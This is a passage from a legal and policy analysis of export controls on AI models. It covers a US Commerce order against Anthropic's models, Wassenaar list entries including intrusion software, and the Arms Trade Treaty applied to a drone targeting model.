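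Spencer Fane objects that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the order and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had a client on the other side of the dispute, but its objection is sound. An exporter can check its conduct against the written conditions of a licence, whereas Anthropic had made only general promises. If Commerce thought the company had broken one, it could send another letter and take the models offline the same evening. Relations did improve, and in a September interview, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the commerce secretary said, "We trust Anthropic."

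### The two provisions in the letter

BIS uses is-informed letters to impose a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent them fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. The letters often precede a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic named no customer and applied to everyone in the world who was not a US citizen or permanent resident.

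One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence by notice for any item, listed or not, if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users. The order therefore did not need ECCN 4E091, which BIS had abandoned. But the section concerns a limited group of countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Portugal, which is a reason for caution about anonymous customers abroad but a poor reason to bar a Canadian who works in Anthropic's office.

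The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It isn't limited to military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The difficulty with relying on it is procedural. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that they read the statute as requiring before officials identify an emerging technology.

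Kessler partly answered the members in his July testimony. There had been no interagency review, and he said none was necessary because is-informed letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is a reasonable defence of a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't address the members' point about the steps in section 4817. Section 744.22 thus allowed Commerce to send a quick letter about a few countries, while section 4817 might support worldwide control, but perhaps only after a process Commerce had skipped.

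### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions allow Commerce to license exports, re-exports and transfers. Neither defines remote use of a model as any of these, so the order needed a theory of what Anthropic was exporting.

The most conservative theory is that Anthropic was exporting the weights. Copying them to a data centre in Frankfurt to serve European customers would be an ordinary export. A foreign engineer in San Francisco who works directly on the weights probably receives a release of technology too. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest published criticism of the order, agree on this point. But a customer who types a question into a website never gets the weights. The theory therefore supports controls on foreign staff and foreign servers, but leaves out almost everyone the shutdown affected.

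Rozenshtein points out that the order also has a perverse result. The people it most clearly bars include some of the researchers Anthropic would need to repair its safeguards, and a lasting ban would make it hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. The first relaxation of the order included Lutnick's exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees, which removed this problem before it became long-term.

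A bolder theory is that access to the model is itself the release, even though people who use Fable 5 see only its replies. Harvard Law Review calls this theory "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology does not count as one because it reveals nothing. BIS advisory opinions that remote computing falls outside the EAR also weigh against the theory, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the bureau's website.

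Commerce might respond that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled person can sometimes do with great effort. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so by the same reasoning the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release.

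The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States. It helps less with a user in Brazil, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. For that user, the question is whether the model left the country, and only its answers did. Comparing a login to a software key does not help Commerce much, because a key normally unlocks a copy that the customer holds, and the user of a hosted model has no copy.

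The November 2026 rule on data centres also counts against the access theory. Renting a chip differs from querying a model, but an agency that considered remote use an export could have controlled the rental itself instead of the chips.

On the remaining theory, each answer the model gives is an export of technology. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. This theory avoids the problem with "release", since an answer plainly reaches the person who asked for it. The same argument has been made under the ITAR, where a chatbot's reply may be technical data.

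The theory that export controls apply to the models' answers does not fit the order that Lutnick issued. The letter named the two models and did not mention their answers or the controlled items that those answers might help to build. Most of what Fable 5 wrote for foreigners presumably had nothing to do with hacking. The answers that worried the government did not exist yet, and BIS itself has said that potential access is not a release. On this theory, a blanket ban makes sense only as a precaution, on the grounds that the safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein accepts this and concludes that the order's justification depended on the disputed facts about the bypass.

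Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he was mainly considering weights and dangerous answers. He shared the essay's doubts about applying the framework to access alone, but the essay could also test the legal theories against the letter's wording. On that wording, the critics have the better argument. Rozenshtein's points would better support an order limited to the weights and certain kinds of cyber assistance than the broader one Anthropic received.

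Harvard Law Review also argues that Anthropic had a plausible defence in the exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was so widely available. Commerce's own theory that giving someone access releases the model strengthens this defence, since Anthropic had given the general public access to Fable 5 three days before the letter arrived. Without that theory, the defence seems doubtful, because the public could use the model but not download it. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

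The government could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorizes them, covers financial dealings and property as well as exports. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review considers this legal route even weaker.

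### The lawsuit and the bills in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the US government in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that the model's output was protected informational material. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction.

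The case ended without a ruling because Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The firm has since advised companies to cover model shutdowns in their contracts by requiring the supplier to warn customers of any export order and to have a substitute model ready. For businesses that depend on one model, that may be the most lasting effect of the episode.

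The Remote Access Security Act, already before Congress, would settle part of the legal question by letting BIS control a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item under US jurisdiction. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) records that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which also has a companion bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) shows no action after 13 January 2026, so the bill has not become law.

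Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. If enacted, the bill would make another order like Lutnick's much easier to defend, since the weights of an American closed-weight model are an item subject to the EAR and Commerce would no longer have to call a chat session a release. It would not specify which models BIS should restrict or how dangerous a model has to be to warrant restriction.

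*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which came on the day of the partial clearance. Under this bipartisan House bill, cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The bill concerns rented chips and would not require licenses for models.

### Releases after the order

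The government requested, rather than ordered, limits on the next prominent American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied in late June by limiting the model to vetted partners. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

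That process was supposed to come from an executive order issued on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release, and officials had 60 days to design classified benchmarks to decide which models to cover. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Spencer Fane argues that the threat of such limits makes the voluntary scheme coercive in practice, and Kessler's answer supports that reading.

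Commerce could make the threat more predictable without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List, once it has identified the technical features that make a model dangerous. Every developer could then check its own model against the same description. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further shortly before the letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a process, which neither the Remote Access Security Act nor the Cloud Security Act would do.

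Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The November chip rule runs to 132 pages, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It was at least public, applied to every exporter and invited comments, though only after it took effect.

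Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that the department increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. The practice also makes it hard to know how often BIS has used this power. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the letter. If another laboratory received such a letter before launch and quietly held its model back, outsiders might see no sign of it.

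## AI models under the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists

The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic with a private letter, but in most other exporting countries, a company first checks whether its product matches an entry on the national control list. Governments take many of those entries from the two lists that the 42 participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement negotiate. Some non-participants also follow the lists, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

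Neither list has an entry for AI models or their weights. The dual-use list mentions "neural computers", but the term refers to hardware built to imitate neurons, which excludes a weights file that runs on ordinary chips. A model is therefore controlled only if it falls under an entry for something else, as software or information that serves a listed item.

### Munitions software and munitions technology

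The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) sorts military items into 22 groups. Most are equipment, such as ML10, which covers military aircraft and drones. ML21 covers software, in three parts:

- ML21.a covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment, or to do the same for other listed software.
- ML21.b names particular kinds of software, including programs that simulate weapons or military operations, work out the effects of weapons, or support military command and intelligence.
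- ML21.c covers software specially designed or modified so that unlisted equipment can perform the military functions of listed equipment.

Later changes to this wording seem to have been small. The UK government's notice to exporters *NTE 2025/13* (2025) describes the ML21 amendments Britain adopted that year as editorial.

The missile seeker's vision model clearly falls under ML21.a, because the missile cannot find its target without it. ML21.c matters when no listed weapon is involved. For example, a company might fine-tune a vision model so that a shop-bought quadcopter can follow a tank and dive into it. The quadcopter is not listed, but the model gives it the function of a guided weapon, so ML21.c covers the model as munitions software. A note refers exporters of ordinary computers with such software installed to the entries for military equipment, so a laptop sold with the model on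 it may also count as military equipment.

A language model for military staff work is easier to classify under the Wassenaar lists than under the ITAR. One paragraph of ML21.b covers command and intelligence software, but only if it is specially designed both for military use and for that task. A model that compares plans and drafts orders for a brigade comes close to meeting this test. Its developer could argue that fine-tuning only modifies a civilian product, since this paragraph omits the words "or modified", which appear in ML21.a and ML21.c. That argument is weak if the company sells the fine-tuned model only to armies.

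The paragraph on simulating military operations has the same double test, so it does not cover a general chatbot that can play a war game on request. The paragraph on weapons effects has no such test. It covers software "for determining the effects" of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a general model can estimate a blast radius on request. The natural reading of "for" is that determining these effects must be the software's purpose, which would exclude a general chatbot, but a strict licensing office could read it differently.

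ML22 covers technology "required" to develop, produce, operate, maintain or repair anything on the munitions list. Wassenaar's examples of technical data include blueprints, formulae, tables and "models". SIPRI concludes that algorithms, training data and trained models could all conceivably qualify. Technology "required" for a listed item stays under control even when it also suits an unlisted one. If a missile seeker's weights were "required" technology, for example, they would stay controlled even if they also worked in a camera that spots forest fires.

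### "Specially designed or modified" and "required"

Wassenaar's lists put defined terms in double quotation marks and leave all other words with their dictionary meaning. They define "required" but not "specially designed", so they have no counterpart to the long American definition of "specially designed", which releases five kinds of item.

National offices have to decide what "specially designed" means, and SIPRI reports that some apply it more strictly than others. One office might control software only if the developer made it solely for a listed item, while another might control any software that the developer gave features to serve the listed item, whatever else it can do. A vision model tuned for both military drones and wildlife surveys would need a licence from the second office but not the first.

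The Munitions List defines "modified" only for certain equipment, such as naval components and field generators. For these, it means a change that gives a non-military item military capabilities equivalent to those of an item specially designed for military use. The definition does not govern ML21, but it is a sensible guide to fine-tuning because it depends on what the change achieved. Fine-tuning a model on office memos would not meet it, however long the training.

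The definition of "required" covers only the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions. (American law uses the same phrase in its test for "specially designed".) Suppose an entry covered sensors that identify a vehicle beyond five kilometres. If a sensor reaches three kilometres with a commercial model and six with a fine-tuned one, the fine-tuning is the portion responsible for passing the threshold. As under the ITAR, an exporter who keeps the fine-tuning in a separate add-on file could argue that only that file needs a licence.

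The same two tests apply to the dual-use list, where each category has a section for software and another for technology. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which reproduces these rules for the EU, also exempts most retail software from control. The seller must offer the software from stock without restriction, including online, and the buyer must be able to install it without substantial help. A packaged vision program from a web shop would qualify even if it matched a dual-use entry, but ML21 has no retail exemption.

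### Evidence of intent, stage by stage

Both tests are hard to apply to a file of numbers, so SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. The developer first sets the model's goals, then prepares the data, chooses the learning method, and trains the model.

A face-recognition model is a useful test case. It turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A program then compares the list with a stored gallery. Suppose a company sells such a model off the shelf for unlocking doors, and a foreign drone maker buys it.

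The algorithm is of a type in general use, so it is weak evidence of the model's purpose. SIPRI thinks basic learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test even where the finished model would pass it. The training data are portraits sorted by person, which shows that the developer wanted to tell people apart but does not indicate a military purpose. The trained model works at the range of a door camera. No listed item depends on it, so it is outside ML21 and ML22, even if the buyer installs it on a weapon. The buyer's plans matter only under end-use controls.

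Suppose the company then retrains the model on the drone maker's own footage. The algorithm and most of what the weights encode stay the same. But the images come from a moving aircraft at 200 metres, in poor light and at steep angles, and the drone maker's staff have labelled the person the drone should follow in each frame. No one would prepare such data for a door lock. Training on it lets the model pick out the person to follow in this kind of footage, which the original model could not do.

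The classification also depends on whether the model serves a listed item. If the drone is "specially designed or modified for military use", ML10 covers it, and ML21.a covers a model modified to help operate it. If the drone is civilian and the retraining turns it into a weapon, ML21.c is the better fit. If the drone maker supplies mountain-rescue teams, the munitions list does not apply, however similar the footage. The dual-use list has an entry for long-endurance drones and another for software that operates them, so a rescue drone that steers itself towards a recognised face could fall there. A model that only searches the video after landing does not operate the drone, so the software entry would not cover it.

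The footage needs its own classification if the drone maker sends it abroad for training. It might be technology required to develop listed software. ML17 also lists "libraries", meaning collections of technical information that can improve a system's performance when the system refers to them. A gallery of vehicle signatures on board a military drone fits that definition well, but training footage fits less well because the drone never refers to it in flight.

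SIPRI does not propose this method as a replacement for ordinary classification. One weakness is that the developer holds most of the evidence, and a company that buys ready-made data or keeps few records leaves less of it.

### The intrusion-software control

Wassenaar has listed a software capability before, and that case is the best available guide to how an AI entry might fare. In December 2013, when companies were selling spyware to governments, the participants agreed to controls on surveillance tools. One control concerned "intrusion software", which evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

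The participants controlled systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself, because a traveller with an infected phone would then have been exporting it.

Security researchers objected when BIS proposed American rules in May 2015. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and sends it with an explanation to the product's maker. If the exploit defeats a protection, the explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software, so researchers could have needed a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its own program. Firms that sell security-testing tools objected for a similar reason, because their products generate exploits on purpose.

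According to NTI, the US government had accepted by March 2016 that the text needed renegotiating. The participants agreed a narrower version in December 2017. It used "command and control" in place of the broad wording about operation and communication, and it exempted certain software-updating tools and technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS adopted the control only in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

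The entry covers software specially designed or modified for generating intrusion software. It probably does not cover a general model that can write exploits, however well, because a model such as a coding assistant is designed to write all kinds of code. It much more clearly covers a model fine-tuned on thousands of working exploits to produce new ones, because the fine-tuning modifies the model for that purpose.

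A model like Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, falls between these two. An official might argue that removing safeguards modified the product for writing exploits. That argument is weak where the safeguards are separate classifiers, because removing them doesn't change the weights.

The 2017 changes help developers who fine-tune models for defence less than one might expect. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers technology, so a researcher can freely send a vendor an explanation, but the weights of a model that writes exploits are more likely to be software. The retail exemption might free the weights from control if the company sells the model to anyone without restriction, so a company that screens its buyers could face tighter control than one that doesn't. Oddly, an exploit that the model writes is usually outside the control because it is intrusion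 software, while a tutorial on how to write one may be controlled technology.

The munitions list separately covers software specially designed or modified for "military offensive cyber operations", including cyber reconnaissance. NTI's record for 2019 includes new controls on cyber-warfare. A model that a contractor fine-tunes to break into an enemy's air-defence network falls under the munitions list entry. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure and incident response covers only non-military defence.

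### Why the lists have no AI entry

The participants decide by consensus, so any one of the 42 can block an addition to the lists. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS. Russia is a participant, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Expulsion would need a unanimous vote, including Russia's. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) reports that Russia has vetoed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

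Wassenaar participants still agree on some changes to the control lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of certain temperature sensors. It does not mention AI. NTI's summaries of the 2022 and 2023 meetings do not mention it either. They record changes on subjects such as supersonic flight, submarine propulsion and high-performance electronics. CSIS, writing before the December 2024 meeting, refers to an effort to bring highly advanced AI applications into the framework but describes no draft entry. Participants negotiate in private, so a government may have proposed an AI entry without success.

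In late November 2026, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the December 2025 text. The next plenary was due in Vienna the following month.

Russia is only partly to blame for the lack of a Wassenaar entry for AI models. A list entry needs a technical description, and the American attempt to write one for weights relied on the number of training operations, a poor measure of military danger. SIPRI notes that governments have never codified which military uses of AI carry the gravest risks. Recent diplomacy has not helped. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a November meeting failed to agree on treaty negotiations because the United States and Russia opposed them.

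China does not participate in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which weakens the case for adding general models to its lists. Participants would be restricting their own companies while DeepSeek and Moonshot kept supplying the same customers. This objection is weaker for a model that a contractor trains for one particular weapon, because a general Chinese model is no substitute for it.

### National and European additions

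The arrangement lets participants control more than its common lists require. In 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands and Japan added national controls, mainly on quantum computing and chipmaking. That September BIS created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls, covering 24 technologies, and CSIS describes this system as functioning like a multilateral regime in its own right. CSIS's timeline of these measures includes no control on AI models.

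The EU is not a Wassenaar participant, although all its members except Cyprus are. The European Commission maintains a common EU dual-use list, which it updated six times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). These updates mostly copied what the international regimes had agreed. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all committed to controlling additional items, and the Commission added those too. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* identifies these items, the "500 series", as the first entries that the regimes had not agreed.

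The latest update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a trade-software company, lists equipment for making advanced chips under entry 3B501 and a longer list of integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) adds that the new items include some advanced computing chips. Neither mentions AI models. Europe's position is thus close to the American one since ECCN 4E091 was rescinded: both control chips but have no controls written for model weights.

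EU members can also list items nationally. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that the Commission publishes these lists together so that other members can require licences for the same items. This partly addresses a concern Valdis Dombrovskis, then a Commission vice-president, raised in 2024, that goods controlled by one member can move freely to another that does not control them and leave the EU from there. Sending a weights file this way takes minutes, and the second country can require a licence but does not have to.

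The United Kingdom has kept its own lists since leaving the EU. It adopted a new round of dual-use changes on 16 December 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* (2025). An exporter with offices in London, Paris and Warsaw now has to check three sets of entries for one model, though probably none of them will cover most general models.

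### Unlisted models and embargoed countries

The catch-all for military use in embargoed countries can still apply to an unlisted model. The EU's version limits military end use to three cases: building the item into listed military equipment; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment; and using unfinished products in a plant that makes such equipment.

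If a buyer in a country under a UN arms embargo puts the off-the-shelf face-recognition model in a military drone, that is military end use. If an army headquarters there uses the same model to control its front gate, that probably is not military end use, since nobody has built the model into military equipment. For the same reason, using a chatbot to draft the army's letters is not military end use.

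The seller's duties are the same as for technical assistance, and depend on what the national authority has told it or what it already knows. Member states can extend these duties to exporters who only suspect such a use, and the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists those that have. Suspicion matters for software because the seller of a downloadable program often knows little about its buyer beyond a name and a payment card.

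A separate EU rule covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It applies only to tools specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so it does not cover a door-entry system but might cover a version built to pick faces out of a crowd using hidden cameras.

### SIPRI's proposals and the cost of wider controls

SIPRI would like governments to clarify which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and to publish guidance on when a model is "required" or "specially designed or modified". It also suggests new Wassenaar or EU entries for sensitive applications such as face recognition, and wider end-use controls for risky destinations and users. But it warns that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely useful models and training data without seriously disrupting AI development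 and ordinary trade.

Guidance looks like the best option for the effort involved. It doesn't require consensus among Wassenaar members, and it would help the company that retrained the face model learn in advance whether its national export-control office is concerned about the footage, the drone or both. It would not address the off-the-shelf version of the model.

A face-recognition entry would cover off-the-shelf products, and the warning applies most strongly here because phones, airports and banks use the same technique. Drafters would need a parameter that separates these uses from a targeting system, perhaps accuracy at long range or from a moving platform, but ordinary products tend to improve past such limits. The intrusion-software entry was aimed at spyware but also covered the work of people who repair software, and the participants took four years to narrow it. Russia could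 also veto corrections to a face-recognition entry.

Wider end-use controls seem the more promising way to deal with general models, since a hospital and a militia can download the same file and only the militia raises a concern. These controls leave most trade unrestricted, but they require sellers to find out who their customers are. That is manageable for a firm that signs ten contracts a year and very hard for one with a million anonymous accounts.

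Any of these schemes would be hard to enforce. Weights files cross borders without going through customs, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to show that a transfer took place. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

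## An AI targeting model under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Wassenaar lists help governments decide which exports need a licence, but each government decides for itself when to refuse one. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) requires its members to refuse some exports, but it covers a model only if the model is connected with a listed weapon.

Suppose a company in a member state makes a drone that fires guided missiles. Its targeting model finds vehicles and people in the drone's camera footage and marks those it classifies as military targets. The company sells the drone to a foreign air force with the model installed. Two years later, it sends the same customer new weights over the internet. It then sells the weights alone to another country, which runs them on drones it built itself.

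### The model inside the drone

Article 2 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers combat aircraft, attack helicopters, battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, warships, large-calibre artillery, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. An armed drone fits best under combat aircraft. Article 5 bars members from defining that category more narrowly than the UN Register of Conventional Arms did when the treaty took effect on 24 December 2014.

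That date leaves some room for dispute. The UN added "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" to the Register's heading only later (Varisco, Maletta and Robin, *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, 2021), so a government could argue that the older category did not include them. The case for including them is stronger, because the experts who review the Register have reaffirmed that its categories include unmanned systems that meet their descriptions (ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, *Chair's Report to CSP12*, 2026). Coverage of smaller or more unusual systems is less certain. *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups, warns that some uncrewed systems may fall outside the treaty, depending on how each state reads it.

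If the treaty covers the drone, nobody has to classify the model separately. The licensing officer assesses the drone with everything in it, including the model, which affects what the air force can do with the drone.

Article 3 covers ammunition "fired, launched or delivered by" the listed weapons. If the drone's missile or bomb has its own targeting model, the officer assesses that model along with the munition. The article does not cover a weights file sent separately, because no weapon fires, launches or delivers it. A hobby quadcopter that uses the model to drop hand grenades might fall outside the treaty altogether, because if it does not count as a combat aircraft, the grenades are not ammunition for a listed weapon.

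### The update

The treaty defines a "transfer" as export, import, transit, trans-shipment or brokering, but does not define these terms. Varisco and colleagues report that early drafts described a transfer as a change of title or control together with the physical movement of equipment, which would have excluded a download. The final text omits that description, which helps the case for counting the update as an export, although the negotiators were probably not thinking of software. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found in its work on 3D printing that states have no shared interpretation of how export controls apply to digital files.

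Software companies usually license their products and keep ownership, and the treaty does not specify whether a transfer requires a change of owner. Switzerland and a few other members have declared that gifts, loans and leases count as transfers. The treaty's exception covers only weapons that a member state moves for its own use and continues to own, such as drones it sends on a peacekeeping mission.

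Even if the update is an export, the treaty applies only if it covers what is exported. The only provision likely to cover it is Article 4, on parts and components, which applies where the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon.

The argument for coverage is that a drone's camera is plainly a component, and the model that interprets the camera's images is just as necessary for finding targets. The treaty does not define "parts and components", and legal commentators cited by Varisco and colleagues think members may have broad discretion in interpreting Article 4. The treaty's purposes include reducing human suffering, and Article 5 encourages members to apply it to "the broadest range of conventional arms".

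The argument against coverage depends on the word "assemble". The air force already has a finished drone, and better weights do not enable it to build another. Article 5 is a weak answer because it encourages members to include more kinds of arms but does not make an upgrade a part. The argument seems right for an ordinary update. It is less convincing if the customer bought an unarmed surveillance drone and the update supplies the software the drone needs to fire missiles, because the update would then help turn it into a combat aircraft.

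Article 7(7) encourages a member to reassess an export authorisation if it later learns of "new relevant information". A planned update that would give the air force's drones the ability to pick out individual people could be such information. The government could then halt future deliveries, but could not undo past ones. Control Arms (2026) argues that open-ended licences are inconsistent with this provision, but no delegation took up the point at the working group's March 2026 meeting.

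### The weights alone

If the second country's drones already fire missiles under a pilot's control, they are combat aircraft before the weights arrive, and the objection to the update applies here too. The weights matter more if the country has airframes, engines and warheads but no way to guide them to a target.

Even then, members could read Article 4 in two ways. On the narrow reading, the shipment must contain enough parts to build the weapon, as a kit does, so a weights file could never qualify. On the wider reading, the shipment need only complete what the buyer already has. Weights could meet that test, but only if software can be a "part". The company would have a harder time denying coverage if it sold the weights on a circuit board that plugs into the drone, because the board is clearly a component. The same file sent as a download might not be covered. This is an odd result for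 a treaty about human suffering, but it follows from wording written for hardware.

None of the treaty's articles on scope or licensing mentions software, technology or services. Technology appears in the preamble only in a statement that controls should not hamper peaceful trade in it. The technical assistance in Article 16 is help for states in carrying out the treaty. The negotiators considered matching Wassenaar's wider coverage and decided against it. In the survey by Varisco and colleagues, which 35 states answered, one respondent wanted the treaty to cover technical assistance services. Under the present text, the treaty would not apply if the company's engineers travelled to the second country and fine-tuned its targeting model, although American law would treat similar work by an American company as a defense service.

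Treaty members can control model weights and fine-tuning services under national law. The UK government's *UK Military List* (2025) has the heading "Military goods, software and technology", and in 2021 more than a third of members had control lists aligned with the Wassenaar or EU lists. EU members also apply eight common criteria to exports of military technology and equipment. If model weights were on the French military list, a French licensing officer would therefore have to assess their likely use, however Article 4 of the treaty is interpreted.

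The gap therefore matters most in countries without such lists. Of the 64 members whose first implementation reports were public in 2021, 12 had no national control list. Article 4 requires every member to regulate parts and components, but Control Arms counts only 53 that do. In the other 65, officials would have no rule for stopping the circuit board or the download.

### The duties that coverage brings

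Article 6 prohibits a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or the member's other treaty obligations. It also prohibits a transfer if the government knows, when it authorises it, that the buyer would use the items for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Governments will rarely know this about a new targeting model, so most decisions fall under Article 7.

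Article 7 requires the officer to assess, before export, whether the items would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them to "commit or facilitate" serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The officer must also consider the risk of serious violence against women and children, and then look for measures that would reduce these risks. If an "overriding risk" remains, the government must refuse the export.

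The treaty's word "facilitate" suits a targeting model, since the model may choose a target without firing anything. "Overriding" is harder to apply because it suggests that a government may weigh the danger against security benefits, whereas the EU's rules require refusal where there is a "clear risk".

If weights did count as a component, only part of the treaty would apply to them. Articles 6 and 7 cover components, but the provisions on diversion (items reaching someone other than the authorised buyer), record-keeping and annual reports require action only for the eight categories of complete weapons. Diversion may be the greatest risk for a file that anyone can copy in minutes, yet Article 11 would not require the exporting state to assess it.

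### Judging a model's likely use

Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli military system, illustrates what a licensing officer would need to know. In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used Lavender in Gaza to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

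Lavender was not exported, and a similar system sold abroad on its own would probably fall outside the treaty, because software that ranks people is neither an aircraft nor a part of one. An export officer would have to assess it only if it were part of a larger weapons sale. If the reporting is right, much depended on the army's choices about how many names to accept and how long to check each one, which an officer could not have discovered by examining the software.

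Test results can mislead an officer for a related reason. Suppose the company's drone model recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian ones. In a battle where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it marks:

0.90 × 500 = 450 military vehicles

0.05 × 500 = 25 civilian vehicles

About one marked vehicle in 19 is civilian. Over a city where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the same weights mark:

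0.90 × 10 = 9 military vehicles

0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 civilian vehicles

Now about five in six of the objects the model marks are civilian. The officer therefore has to ask where the buyer will fly the drones and whether an operator checks each target before firing. A mistaken strike is not always a serious violation of humanitarian law, but firing without checks at everything the model marks over that city very probably would be.

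Much of the remaining evidence concerns the buyer. At the March 2026 meeting, governments said they used diplomatic reports, open sources, the work of non-governmental organisations and the recipient's past record. For a model, the officer should also ask who can retrain it or lower the score at which it marks a target.

Those answers determine which safeguards are realistic. In the first sale, a licence could require the company to limit the model to vehicles and have the drone log each operator's decision. With the update, the company has some leverage because it can withhold new weights if the logs show that operators approve targets without looking. In the third sale, the buyer holds the file and can remove the limits by further fine-tuning, so the officer must rely almost entirely on the buyer's record and promises.

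### The conferences and the states outside

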